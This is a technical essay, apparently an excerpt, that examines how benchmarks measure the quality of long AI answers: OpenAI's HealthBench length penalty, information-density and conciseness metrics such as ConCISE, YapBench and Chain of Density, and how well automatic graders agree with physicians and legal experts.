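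The result for Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional is more debatable. Anthropic's Opus 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before the length adjustment and trails it by 1.3 after. Calculating from the scores gives an average answer length of about 5,460 characters for Opus 5 and 3,120 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models would tie at a penalty of 1.19 points per 500 characters, so Opus 5 would lead again if OpenAI's penalty were about a fifth lower.

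An error of that size seems quite possible. OpenAI estimated the penalty from its own models, and Claude's extra characters may contain more or less useful content than theirs. KMed-31B's developers also graded the answers with a different judge, GPT-5-mini; OpenAI's original tests used GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. A more lenient judge could give long answers more credit, which would change the slope.

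There is no sign that OpenAI chose the penalty to favour its own models. Still, a fairer comparison would be to run Opus 5 at several verbosity settings and estimate the slope from its own scores, or to ask it for answers of about 3,100 characters and score those.

### Very long answers

A linear length penalty is least plausible for very long answers. An experimental version of KMed-31B scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment and 3.8 after it, so its answers must have averaged about 8,700 characters. The highest average for any OpenAI model in the system cards is 4,863, for GPT-5.1 on HealthBench Professional. At the penalty rate used for HealthBench Hard, a perfect answer of about 14,800 characters would score zero.

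An answer can meet only so many criteria, so the benefit of length should level off, as it appeared to in tests of the diagnostic system MDIA. A linear penalty keeps subtracting points at the same rate, so it eventually removes more than length could have added. Length-controlled AlpacaEval is less prone to this because the length term in its regression flattens out when the difference in length between two answers is large.

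A reader may think that an 8,700-character answer deserves a low score whatever it contains. In that case, the length penalty reflects a preference for short answers, and its size should be based on what readers want, which a line fitted to rubric scores can't measure.

### Answers under 2,000 characters

At the other extreme, the formula would raise a blank answer's score from zero to 12.0 on HealthBench and 15.7 on Hard. The unadjusted score is zero because a blank answer meets no criteria and contains no faults. For comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports an adjusted score of 20.2 on Hard for GPT-5.3 Instant.

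This looks absurd, but the choice of 2,000 characters makes no difference to comparisons between models. The formula can be rewritten as:

adjusted score = s − cL + 2,000c

The last term is the same for every answer, so replacing 2,000 with 1,000 or 3,000 would shift all the scores equally. The slope does affect the gaps between scores, so on HealthBench a 4,000-character answer has to earn 24 points to beat a blank one. Any useful answer should manage that. A long answer with several serious faults might not, but in that case the blank one may be better.

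The bonuses for real models are smaller. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters on HealthBench, and the length adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. On HealthBench Hard, it averaged 1,450 characters, and the adjustment raised its score from 27.1 to 31.4.

Bonuses of this size can hide a loss of content. OpenAI gives GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant the same adjusted score on HealthBench, 49.6. Before adjustment, the older model scored 50.8 and the newer one 47.9, and the newer model's answers were about a fifth shorter. The tie doesn't show whether GPT-5.3 Instant left out padding or useful advice. Results on HealthBench Professional suggest that it left out at least some useful advice. Its answers there were 688 characters shorter than the older model's and scored 6.6 points lower before adjustment, and the formula makes up for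 only 2.0 of those points.

One alternative is to penalize long answers without rewarding short ones, as TREC's length allowance did. The blank answer would then score zero. However, answers of 1,000 and 2,000 characters with the same content would tie, and the choice of 2,000 as the limit would start to matter. One limit would be hard to defend for both a yes-or-no question and a request for a treatment plan. TREC's allowance at least grew with the number of nuggets in the answer.

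Dropping the bonus would also put GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on Hard in doubt. Judging by average lengths, Sol would keep its 31.1 points and GPT-5.5 would still have 31.5.

### What the penalty discourages

OpenAI adjusts scores for length mainly because a developer could otherwise raise a model's score by making its answers longer without making them safer or more useful. The penalty makes this harder without discouraging much useful content.

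In the insulin example, addressing the patient's fear of needles is worth 6 of the 22 available points, or about 27 points out of 100. Under HealthBench's penalty, a 150-character sentence lowers the score by 0.9 points. If we ignore the risk of introducing a new fault, adding the sentence raises the expected score when it has more than about a 3% chance of meeting the criterion. For 500 characters of advice, that threshold rises to about 11%. The penalty therefore gives a model little reason to leave out something that probably matters, but it lowers the score for repetition, digressions and additions that are very unlikely to meet a criterion.

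The HealthBench formula would also rank the answers to the kettle question sensibly. If the rubric gives equal points for each of the five steps, and the answers have 300, 750 and 1,875 characters, as assumed earlier, A scores 70.2, B 107.5 and C 100.7. Scores above 100 are odd, but B comes first, whereas the rubric alone would give B and C the same score.

The adjusted score is length-neutral only in some senses. It should be roughly uncorrelated with length across the runs OpenAI used to fit the line, because the adjustment removes the average trend. But it fails the padding test and the surplus test, because adding empty or unneeded text lowers the score. If two answers meet the same criteria, the shorter one now scores higher.

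A longer answer can still score higher if it gains more points than the length penalty removes. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 wrote 510 more characters than GPT-5.4, which lowered its score by 1.5 points, but its unadjusted score was 5.3 points higher. OpenAI notes that the models' prompts contain no details of the penalty, so the scores reflect how much a model normally writes under the test's instructions. A developer could still train a model to write less.

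OpenAI publishes the unadjusted score and the average length next to the adjusted score, which is perhaps the most useful part of the practice. A reader who thinks the penalty is too high can substitute a lower one and see which rankings change. Some rankings hold even without a penalty. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol before adjustment, with slightly shorter answers.

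## Can information per token measure quality?

Information per token is a poor measure of quality by itself, because it usually ranks a short, incomplete answer above a longer, complete one. But it detects padding, which claim precision and key-point recall mostly miss, so it can help to choose between complete answers.

### What researchers call information density

Researchers who calculate information density measure the useful content in very different ways, and some of their measures don't divide by length at all. Here are seven versions:

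| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Supported claims per word | supported claims ÷ words in the answer |
| Key points per word | key points the answer contains ÷ words in the answer |
| Rubric score per character | rubric score ÷ characters in the answer |
| Named entities per token | distinct people, places, dates and so on ÷ tokens in the answer |
| Share that survives compression | words left after compression ÷ words in the answer |
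| Overlap with a reference | overlap precision × brevity penalty |
| Direct rating | an LLM judge's rating out of 100 ÷ 100 |

Counting claims is the most direct approach. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines information density as the number of atomic facts in an answer divided by the answer's length. Taken literally, that formula counts a false claim the same as a true one, so it is safer to count only supported claims.

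Even a supported claim may be useless. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls supported but irrelevant claims "filler". Every method it tested that gave long answers produced some biographies with an unusually large amount of filler. It also gives examples of VeriScore counting repeated claims, and text that makes no real claim, as supported.

Adding "Lemons contain citric acid" to answer A in the kettle example raises its supported claims per 100 words from 6.7 to 7.8, because the sentence adds a claim in only four words. It also lowers the answer's key points per 100 words from 5.0 to 4.7, so both density measures fail the surplus test.

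Named entities are easier to count than claims because standard software can find them. But counting them works better for news than for instructions, since a perfect answer about the kettle would contain hardly any.

In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) measure information density by comparing a text's wording with a reference. Their test, OrderProbe, gives a model the four characters of a Chinese, Japanese or Korean idiom in the wrong order. The model must restore the order and explain the idiom in one line. The explanation's density is its overlap precision multiplied by a brevity penalty. Overlap precision is roughly the share of the explanation's wording that also appears in a reference definition. Kang and colleagues give no formula for the penalty, but they say it lowers the score of an explanation that is longer than the reference without a proportional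 gain in meaning. Padding therefore lowers the score twice, because overlap precision already divides by the explanation's length.

A model's density score can also fall when its success rate rises. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write out its reasoning before answering, it restored 41.6% of the idioms instead of 30.5%, but its density score fell from 0.540 to 0.246. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on both measures under the same instruction. This kind of score would work poorly for ordinary questions, because a good answer can use quite different words from the reference.

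The simplest method is to ask a judge to rate the answer. In *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025), Llama 3 70B rates how well an answer balances conciseness with informativeness. Answers that are too brief or too long should both lose marks, so this rating at least aims at something better than a ratio. Muhamed used it to compare six systems on 4,719 biomedical questions. The two systems with the highest density ratings also came first and second on coherence, relevance, correctness and recall. Muhamed had no human ratings to check against, so it is hard to tell whether these systems were simply better or the judge's general impression of an answer influenced its density rating.

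### Measuring how much an answer can lose

Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, measure conciseness without a reference answer or a list of key points. They call an answer concise if nobody can remove a word from it without harming its meaning or accuracy. To estimate how close an answer comes to this, they have a language model compress it in three ways:

1. An abstractive summary restates the main ideas in new words.
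2. An extractive summary keeps the most relevant sentences as they are.
3. A pruned version deletes every word that the meaning doesn't need.

A language model then checks whether each version keeps the original meaning and all the named entities. The formula has no term for a version that fails this check. If |A| is the number of words in the answer, and |AS|, |ES| and |RW| are the numbers of words in the three compressed versions, the score simplifies to:

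ConCISE = (|AS| + |ES| + |RW|) / 3|A|

For example, a 100-word answer that compresses to 60, 70 and 50 words scores 0.60.

(The paper actually defines |AS|, |ES| and |RW| as the differences in length between the answer and its compressed versions. The score would then be the share of words removed, and wordy answers would score higher. But Ghafari and colleagues report that higher scores went with higher human ratings of conciseness, so they probably meant the lengths of the versions themselves.)

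ConCISE was tested on answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages, along with padded versions in which GPT-4o added repetition and filler but kept the same facts. Three people rated the conciseness of the answers on a five-point scale and chose the more concise answer in a series of pairs. The rank correlation between ConCISE and the human ratings was 0.628 when GPT-4o did the compression, and between 0.473 and 0.537 with three other models. In the paired comparisons, ConCISE agreed with people in 90% to 94% of cases. When a language model was asked to judge conciseness directly, its ratings had a correlation of −0.108 with the human ratings, and it agreed with people on 39% of pairs, which is below chance.

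This result came from an easy test. The instructions to GPT-4o required each padded answer to be notably longer than the original. If each pair was an answer and its own padded version, as seems likely, anyone could have picked the more concise one by counting words. Ghafari and colleagues don't report how well a word count would have done. A harder test would include long answers that need their length and short answers that contain padding.

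ConCISE has one advantage over ratios such as claims per word, which is that it doesn't reward leaving things out. If an answer has no padding, cutting it in half leaves the score at about 1. But ConCISE doesn't penalize omissions either, so answer A would lose nothing for failing to mention rinsing. It would also be less effective at catching surplus material than padding. The compressed versions are supposed to preserve the meaning of the original, so much of answer C's chemistry would probably survive compression.

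Even people can find padding hard to identify. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, point out that regulatory disclosures in financial advice can look redundant even though the advice must include them.

### Surprisal is a different quantity

Linguists and some AI researchers use "information density" in another sense, based on how predictable a text is. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it, based on the words before it. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, give the standard definition:

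s(uₙ) = −log P(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

Here uₙ is the nth word or token in the text. If the logarithm is to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word to which the model gave a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and one to which it gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits. Averaging over a text gives its surprisal per token, which *The Density of Thought* (Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses as a measure of density.

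Surprisal per token can't measure useful content, because random text has higher surprisal than almost any other text. Suppose we choose tokens at random, with equal probability, from a model's vocabulary of 50,000. Their average surprisal must be at least log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, however the model distributes its probabilities. Sensible prose is far more predictable, so random text would score higher than any good answer.

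The measure can also give correct answers low scores. If someone asks for the capital of France, a competent model assigns "Paris" a probability close to 1, so the correct answer has almost no surprisal, while the wrong answer "Lyon" has much more. In general, the better a model is at answering a question, the less surprisal it assigns to a correct answer.

Surprisal can still be part of a useful measure. Core, the filter for trivial claims, uses the surprisal of whole claims, and a fact-checker removes the false ones. Gwak and colleagues use a related quantity, a model's uncertainty at each step of its reasoning, to choose between solutions to competition mathematics problems. On one set of problems, choosing the solution in which uncertainty varied most from step to step gave 72.2% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for choosing the one in which it varied least. This variation may help predict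 whether a solution is correct, but it doesn't measure how much a reader would learn from it.

Kalhan and colleagues also measure density by running a program that deletes predictable grammatical words, such as articles and auxiliary verbs. They count a text as denser if the program can delete fewer words. This is closer in spirit to ConCISE, but it would reward writers for leaving out words that make sentences grammatical. They also tried instructing a small model to reason in compact, symbolic notation. Its accuracy on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 50%, a difference of only six problems, which is weak evidence that dense writing makes a model less accurate.

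### Why a ratio favours the shortest answer

The main objection to dividing content by length is that the first things an answer tells us are usually the most valuable. Suppose every sentence has ℓ words, and that sentence k adds an amount of new content cₖ. After n sentences, the density is:

D(n) = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / nℓ

One more sentence changes it by:

D(n+1) − D(n) = (cₙ₊₁/ℓ − D(n)) / (n + 1)

If each sentence adds less information per word than the one before it, it also adds less than the average of all the earlier ones, so every new sentence lowers the density. Density is therefore highest when the answer stops after one sentence. Stopping early raises claim precision in the same way when each new claim is less likely to be supported than the one before it.

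The kettle answers show the result:

| Answer | Words | Supported claims per 100 words | Key points per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | **6.7** | **5.0** |
| B | 150 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| B, padded | 300 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| C | 375 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

Answer A comes first on both measures, although it leaves out two of the five key points. A much worse response could score higher. "Boil diluted vinegar in it" hardly counts as an answer, but it contains two key points in five words, or 40 per 100 words.

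Density can detect padding that precision and recall miss. Doubling B's length with empty words halves both of its densities but leaves its precision at 0.90 and its recall at 1.00. How padded B compares with C depends on what is counted. Padded B is slightly better by key points per word, but much worse by supported claims per word because C's digressions are full of true claims.

The derivation assumes that returns diminish from the first sentence, which is not always true. If an answer opens by restating the question, its density starts at zero and rises as it adds content. Density then peaks when a new sentence contains only as much information per word as the answer has averaged so far. That might be a sensible place to stop, but it doesn't depend on what the reader needs. In a mathematical proof, the last line may be worth more than all the others because the proof fails without it,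 so density could favour finishing.

A ratio also favours short answers more strongly when returns diminish faster. In the GPT-4o biographies that Zhao and colleagues scored, precision fell slowly with length. If the number of claims per word stayed the same, supported claims per word fell by only about 4% between 100 and 500 words. The shortest biography would still score highest, but only narrowly, and a longer one written slightly more concisely could overtake it. Key points run out much sooner, and once an answer has covered the whole list, every additional word lowers its number of key points per word.

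Rubric scores behave more like key points. In the tests of the diagnostic system *MDIA*, longer answers had higher average scores. Dividing the scores by length reverses this ranking if we assume that the shortest answers averaged 1,500 characters and that the other groups averaged the middle of their ranges. The scores per 1,000 characters are then 0.31 for answers below 2,000 characters, 0.27 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.16 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The shortest group would come first as long as its answers averaged less than about 1,730 characters.

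For rubrics, the score that extra characters add is more informative than the average score per character. On Med Evidence Bench, Zhao and colleagues estimated this gain at 0.058 per 1,000 characters. Consider a hypothetical answer of 1,500 characters that scores 0.45, or 0.30 per 1,000 characters. At their estimated rate, another 1,000 characters would raise its score to 0.508 but lower its density to 0.20. Someone deciding whether the extra text is worth reading needs to know the gain of 0.058. The fall in density is almost no help, because density would fall even if the extra text were quite valuable.

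### Using density only for complete answers

One reply is to set a minimum level of coverage and compare densities only among the answers that reach it. If we require all five key points, A drops out and B beats C by 3.3 to 1.3. This works, but it makes density almost redundant, because when every remaining answer contains the same five points, ranking them by density is the same as ranking them from shortest to longest.

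The result then depends heavily on the minimum we choose. If we require only 60% of the points, A qualifies and wins again. A percentage also counts every point equally, though some omissions matter much more than others. MDIA's developers dealt with this by listing what their system must never cut, including drug doses, score thresholds and warning signs, and what it should cut, such as transitional phrases and introductory remarks. Along with a limit of 3,000 characters on the body of the answer, these rules reduced the average length from 4,383 characters to 2,789. Writing such a list takes some knowledge of the subject, but it protects the most important content better than a percentage does.

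Another reply is to report coverage and length as two separate numbers. For the kettle answers, A would score 3/5 in 60 words, B 5/5 in 150 words and C 5/5 in 375 words. By these numbers, B is clearly better than C because it covers as much in fewer words, but the reader still has to choose between A and B. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization* similarly reports density next to fact recall. Length is easier to interpret than density here, because density already depends on how much the answer covers.

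The disadvantage is that two numbers don't give a single ranking, which developers often want. To get one, they have to decide how much length a key point is worth. TREC's length allowance and OpenAI's length adjustment are two different ways of setting that value.

### Measuring the excess

A further possibility is to write the shortest answer that would do, and measure how much longer the real answer is. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench on this idea. If L is the length of a model's answer in characters, and B is the length of the shortest sufficient answer, then:

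YapScore = max(0, L − B)

The score is the number of characters an answer has beyond the shortest sufficient answer, and zero is best. For the question "Who wrote 1984?", the shortest sufficient answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. Using a difference instead of a ratio prevents very short answers from distorting the results. For example, "The capital of France is Paris." is about six times as long as "Paris" but only 26 characters longer.

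YapBench has 304 prompts, all chosen because a short reply is enough. They include 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code and 60 messages that are empty or too vague to act on, such as "fix this". For the vague messages, the shortest sufficient reply is usually a request for clarification. Borisov and colleagues calculate a model's median excess in each category and average the three medians.

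GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest average excess of the 76 models, at 23 characters. GPT-4 averaged 51 and GPT-5.2 averaged 87. More than half of GPT-5.2's total came from vague messages, where its median excess was 190 characters, compared with 49.5 for factual questions and 21 for code. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21.

Some of these differences are small. On the factual questions, GPT-4's median excess was 28 characters, about what it takes to answer in a full sentence instead of a single word, and few readers would object to that. The excess is clearer in other cases. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added facts about Jupiter's size. Those facts were correct, so they would not have lowered claim precision, and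 they would not have affected key-point recall either.

Borisov and colleagues don't check whether the answers are correct. They argue that the factual and coding prompts are so easy that practically any modern model will get them right. That is reasonable for these prompts, but it means that a blank reply would get a perfect score, and it prevents the method from working on harder questions without changes. For example, this 34-word answer covers all five steps of descaling a kettle:

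"Fill the kettle with diluted white vinegar, boil it and leave it for half an hour. Pour it out, rinse the kettle, then boil clean water once and discard it before making a drink."

Measured against it, A has 26 excess words, B has 116 and C has 341, so the incomplete answer again scores best. An excess-length measure therefore needs a coverage requirement, just as density does. With one, B would score best.

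It also needs someone to write the shortest sufficient answer. Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient. This makes the remaining baselines more reliable, but it removes questions where people want different amounts of detail. Reviewers probably couldn't agree on a baseline for a question about whether to have an operation. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts for which detail is useful, so that the benchmark doesn't reward excessive brevity.

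*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about British government services, measures the excess in claims instead of characters. It subtracts the number of facts in the official answer from the number of claims in the model's answer. If we treat each key point about the kettle as one fact, A scores −1, B +5 and C +20. A negative score is a warning that something may be missing, which YapBench can't provide. But omissions and additions can cancel out, so an answer that leaves out two facts and adds two irrelevant ones scores zero, the same as a perfect answer. Padding that makes no claims doesn't change the score, so this measure and YapBench would work better together than separately.

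### How much density do readers want?

The densest version of an answer may not be the best one to read, even if it is complete. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tested this on summaries of 100 news articles. Their procedure, Chain of Density, had GPT-4 write a deliberately vague summary of about 80 words and then rewrite it four times. Each rewrite had to add one to three missing entities, such as people or places, without dropping anything or getting longer.

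The first four authors of the paper then read the five versions in random order and chose the best one for each article:

| Version | Entities per token | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0.129 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 0.148 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 0.158 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 15.5% |

Readers chose the densest version less often than the 20% expected by chance. Adams and colleagues put the preferred density at about 0.15, the average for version 3, which was the median choice. Summaries written by people had almost the same density, 0.151, while GPT-4's summaries under an ordinary prompt had 0.122. But the most popular single version was the second, at 0.129, which is much closer to the ordinary GPT-4 summaries. The results are stronger evidence against a general preference for maximum density among these readers than for any particular ideal density.

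The readers' agreement was also low, at 0.112 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. There were few readers, and they had designed the experiment themselves. These are reasons not to treat 0.15 as a target, especially for answers to questions, where names and places may matter much less than they do in news.

The experiment's strength is that it kept length nearly constant, which most comparisons of density don't do. All five versions averaged between 67 and 72 tokens, so density rose only because the content did. But the added density made the summaries harder to read. In one case, the denser version squeezed a cyberattack on a French television network and the director who confirmed it into a single awkward phrase, and the readers preferred the plainer version. When GPT-4 rated the summaries, its marks for coherence fell from 4.96 out of 5 for the first version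 to 4.61 for the last, while its marks for informativeness levelled off at the fourth.

Other evidence suggests that the right density depends on the question. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people preferred simple explanations unless the event demanded a more complex one. By contrast, the human raters in Hu and colleagues' experiments seldom chose the concise answers. Those answers may have left out things the raters wanted, so the result doesn't necessarily show that they disliked dense writing. To tell whether density or missing content explains such choices, an experiment would have to give readers the same key points at several lengths and measure which version they prefer, how long each takes to read, and how much of it they can use afterwards.

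## How closely do these measures match expert judgment?

Automatic graders can match experts well on single items, such as whether an answer recommends a repeat blood test, but their total scores match experts' overall verdicts less closely. A close match can't prove that a measure is length-neutral, because people often give longer answers higher scores.

A program that matches people's judgments on every item may still fail to identify the answer they prefer. Suppose a program checks the kettle answers against the list of five key points and makes no mistakes. B and C both score 5 out of 5, although most people would prefer B. A program that wrongly misses one step in every answer could still put the answers in the right order.

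### Do graders and physicians agree on single items?

Zhao and colleagues compared an automatic grader with physicians on the laboratory cases in Med Evidence Bench. Three physicians who had not worked on the checklists marked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 cases, criterion by criterion, for a total of 1,296 judgments. The grader agreed with the physicians' majority vote on 94.5% of these and disagreed on about 71, or nearly one for every two answers.

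A percentage like this can overstate how well a grader judges answers. If an answer meets only 15 of 100 criteria, a grader that marks every criterion "not met" without reading the answer is right 85% of the time. Two other statistics guard against this.

One is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the grader's verdicts of that kind that were right, and the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that the grader also gave. The lazy grader gets 0.92 for "not met" and 0 for "met", so its macro-F1 is 0.46.

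The other is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and the lazy grader gets 0.

The Med Evidence Bench grader had a macro-F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.861, while the three physicians averaged 0.904 and 0.810. These scores aren't strictly comparable because the grader was scored against the majority vote of all three physicians, while each physician was scored against the verdict of the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where they differed. The grader was probably about as reliable as one physician.

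Agreement varied with the kind of criterion:

| Criterion | Grader's macro-F1 | Physicians' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying clinical information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Matching evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Clinical recommendation | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying evidence | 0.848 | 0.801 |

The grader did worst on applying evidence, the criterion for whether an answer correctly used a clinical rule in the patient's case. The physicians did worst there too, with individual kappas between 0.48 and 0.69. A grader can't agree closely with experts who disagree among themselves, so its low figure may reflect an ambiguous criterion more than a poor grader. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues don't treat the grader's higher figures on the two evidence criteria as an advantage over physicians.

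The grader did worse than the physicians only on the criteria for critical errors, and the difference is well within the margin of error. These criteria matter for length because they penalize errors in risky extra sentences, so a grader that misses errors weakens the incentive to stop writing.

Disagreement on 5.5% of the judgments could distort the measured effect of length, because 1,000 extra characters raised scores by only 0.058 on the same benchmark. If the grader's mistakes were mostly undeserved credit, and most of them occurred in long answers, they could account for much of that increase. Macro-F1 and kappa would not reveal this, because they don't show whether the grader was too generous or too strict. A more useful check would report undeserved credit and wrongly withheld credit separately for short and long answers.

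Matching key points may be harder than marking clinical criteria. In *Long2RAG*, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87%, compared with 94.5% for the Med Evidence Bench grader. The questions and graders differed, though, and both figures are simple percentages.

### Which expert verdict?

The case for itemised scoring in law rests largely on DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation). Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind WIMPE, introduced it in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*. They used 224 questions about US law, each with a reference answer by a legal editor. The answers separate required information from helpful information, such as supporting cases.

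DeCE calculates precision and recall separately:

1. For precision, a language model lists the elements of an answer, such as rules, conditions and citations, and checks each one against the whole reference answer.
2. For recall, it turns the required information into a list of criteria and checks whether the answer meets each one.

In one example, about medical malpractice claims in Minnesota, the reference supports four of an answer's six elements, so precision is 0.67. The answer meets three of the four criteria, so recall is 0.75. Yu and colleagues combine the two into F2, TREC's F with β set to 2, which gives this example a score of 0.73.

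A true statement that isn't in the reference lowers precision, so DeCE penalises surplus material, but only mildly. If the writer of the Minnesota answer adds the missing requirement in one supported element, the score rises to 0.93. The writer could then add up to seven unsupported elements and still score higher than at the start.

Four US legal experts, each with at least ten years of practice or academic experience, assessed answers in two ways. They marked precision and recall, as DeCE does, for 100 answers that five models wrote to 20 of the questions. They also gave GPT-4o's answer to each of the 224 questions a single overall grade from 0 to 4. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave overall grades under the same rubric.

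These are the correlations with each kind of expert verdict. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship:

| Automatic score | With experts' F2 | With experts' overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE's F2 | **0.78** | 0.46 |
| LLM judge's overall grade | 0.35 | **0.59** |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap with the reference) | 0.11 | 0.34 |

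DeCE agrees better with experts who counted items, and a holistic judge agrees better with experts who gave holistic grades. The DeCE paper's headline figure is 0.78, and *Thomson* (2026), a later report by DeCE's developers, says that the method closes most of the gap between a basic LLM judge and expert agreement. This is true if the experts' F2 is the right standard, but the basic judge was closer to the grades that lawyers gave answers after reading them.

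These results don't show that DeCE is the worse measure. The two columns come from different sets of answers, and a set with answers from only one model probably varies less in quality, which tends to lower correlations. That can explain some of DeCE's fall from 0.78 to 0.46, but not the judge's lead in the second column, where both scored the same answers. The lead is smaller under rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. There, the judge gets 0.47 and DeCE gets 0.40.

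The 0.78 figure is reported as agreement on a total, but it largely reflects agreement on individual items, because the experts' F2 scores came from marking whether answers met specific criteria. F2 was chosen partly because DeCE's recall agreed with the experts' recall (0.80) better than its precision agreed with their precision (0.69). Giving recall more weight, as F2 does, raises the combined figure.

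Only one expert marked each answer, so we don't know how high the correlation could have been. If two experts' scores for the same answers correlate at r, and their errors are independent, a perfect measure of what the scores have in common can't correlate with either expert's scores at more than √r. DeCE's correlation of 0.78 would be the maximum if r were 0.61, but well below the maximum of 0.95 if r were 0.9.

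The separate correlations for precision and recall are more informative than the total:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPTScore | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| G-Eval | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 | 0.39 |

GPTScore and G-Eval are LLM judges that score answers on named qualities, and in this comparison they had the same reference answers as DeCE. RAGChecker compares the claims in an answer with those in the reference. DeCE did no better than GPTScore on precision. Its whole advantage was in recall, where it had a list of what the question required.

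RAGChecker also works from a list, but it counts every claim in the reference equally, including those that are merely helpful. Its low figure suggests that a list works much better when its writer has separated essential claims from optional ones. A measure also needs that separation to pass the surplus test. But the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the claims.

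Experts also checked DeCE's lists of criteria. They left 87% of the 979 criteria unchanged, edited 12%, rejected seven and added 20, but they accepted the whole list for only 54.5% of the questions. Some lists named particular court cases, and the expert changed them to accept any other case that established the same principle. Without that change, a lawyer's good answer that cited a different case would have lost a point.

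The LLM judge's holistic grades seem to have depended most on coverage. The judge rated 71.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers excellent, compared with 17.0% for a version of Llama trained on legal texts. Under DeCE, Gemini had a median recall of almost 1 and a median precision of about 0.42, while the legal model had lower recall and the highest median precision, at about 0.50. The grades favoured coverage partly because the judge was instructed to penalise missing information only if it was required, and to reserve the top grade for answers that had all the required information. The instructions also listed irrelevant and repetitive material as faults, but they gave a clear rule only for omissions.

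### What do people's preferences depend on?

Experts value different things in an answer. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) asked specialists in various fields to compare long answers and explain their choices. Their reasons could conflict, for example when one answer was more complete and the other more concise. The paper concludes that a single overall score for answer quality isn't meaningful.

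That conclusion is a little too strong, since people have to choose between answers and developers have to choose between models. But it limits what agreement with a single verdict can mean. If one expert prefers kettle answer A because it is short and another prefers B because it is complete, no measure can match both preferences.

One solution is to tell experts what to value. Under the guidelines for *LFQA-E* (2024), a test of methods for judging long answers, annotators who know the subject list the information units in a reference answer, then decide which of two answers is more informative and complete, or call a tie. Fluency is not a primary criterion. These instructions should make the verdicts more consistent, but they also make the judging resemble key-point recall done by hand. We would therefore expect an automatic version of key-point recall to agree with these annotators, but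 that agreement wouldn't show which answers they would have preferred without these instructions.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) studies freer choices on a much larger scale, using 1.3 million preferences between pairs of long answers. Specialists supplied only a small part of them. Most come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, in a dataset that treats a comment as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier one despite having less time to collect votes. The rest come from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and from an existing set of judgments by experts and non-experts.

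Jahan and colleagues scored the answers in a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine features, from grammar to completeness. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that uses the differences in scores to estimate the probability that people preferred one answer. It predicted the human choice in 68.3% of test pairs. GPT-4o, which read both answers and picked one, matched the human choice in 69.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with the regression, and Llama 4 Scout matched the human choice in 68.4%.

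Guessing would be right half the time, so all four methods leave a great deal unexplained. Some of that must be disagreement among the voters, which no method can predict. A language model supplied the regression's scores for completeness, coherence, relevance and fluency, so any length bias in those scores could carry over to its results. This is a reason to doubt Jahan and colleagues' claim that the regression is free of verbosity bias.

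The regression's weights are worth a closer look:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | +0.59 |
| Completeness | +0.41 |
| Conciseness | +0.17 |
| Factuality | +0.05 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Scores for all five features run from 1 to 5. A one-point lead on completeness multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.5, compared with only 1.05 for factuality. The factuality score is a measure of claim precision from VeriScore, so claim precision barely helps predict which answer people chose.

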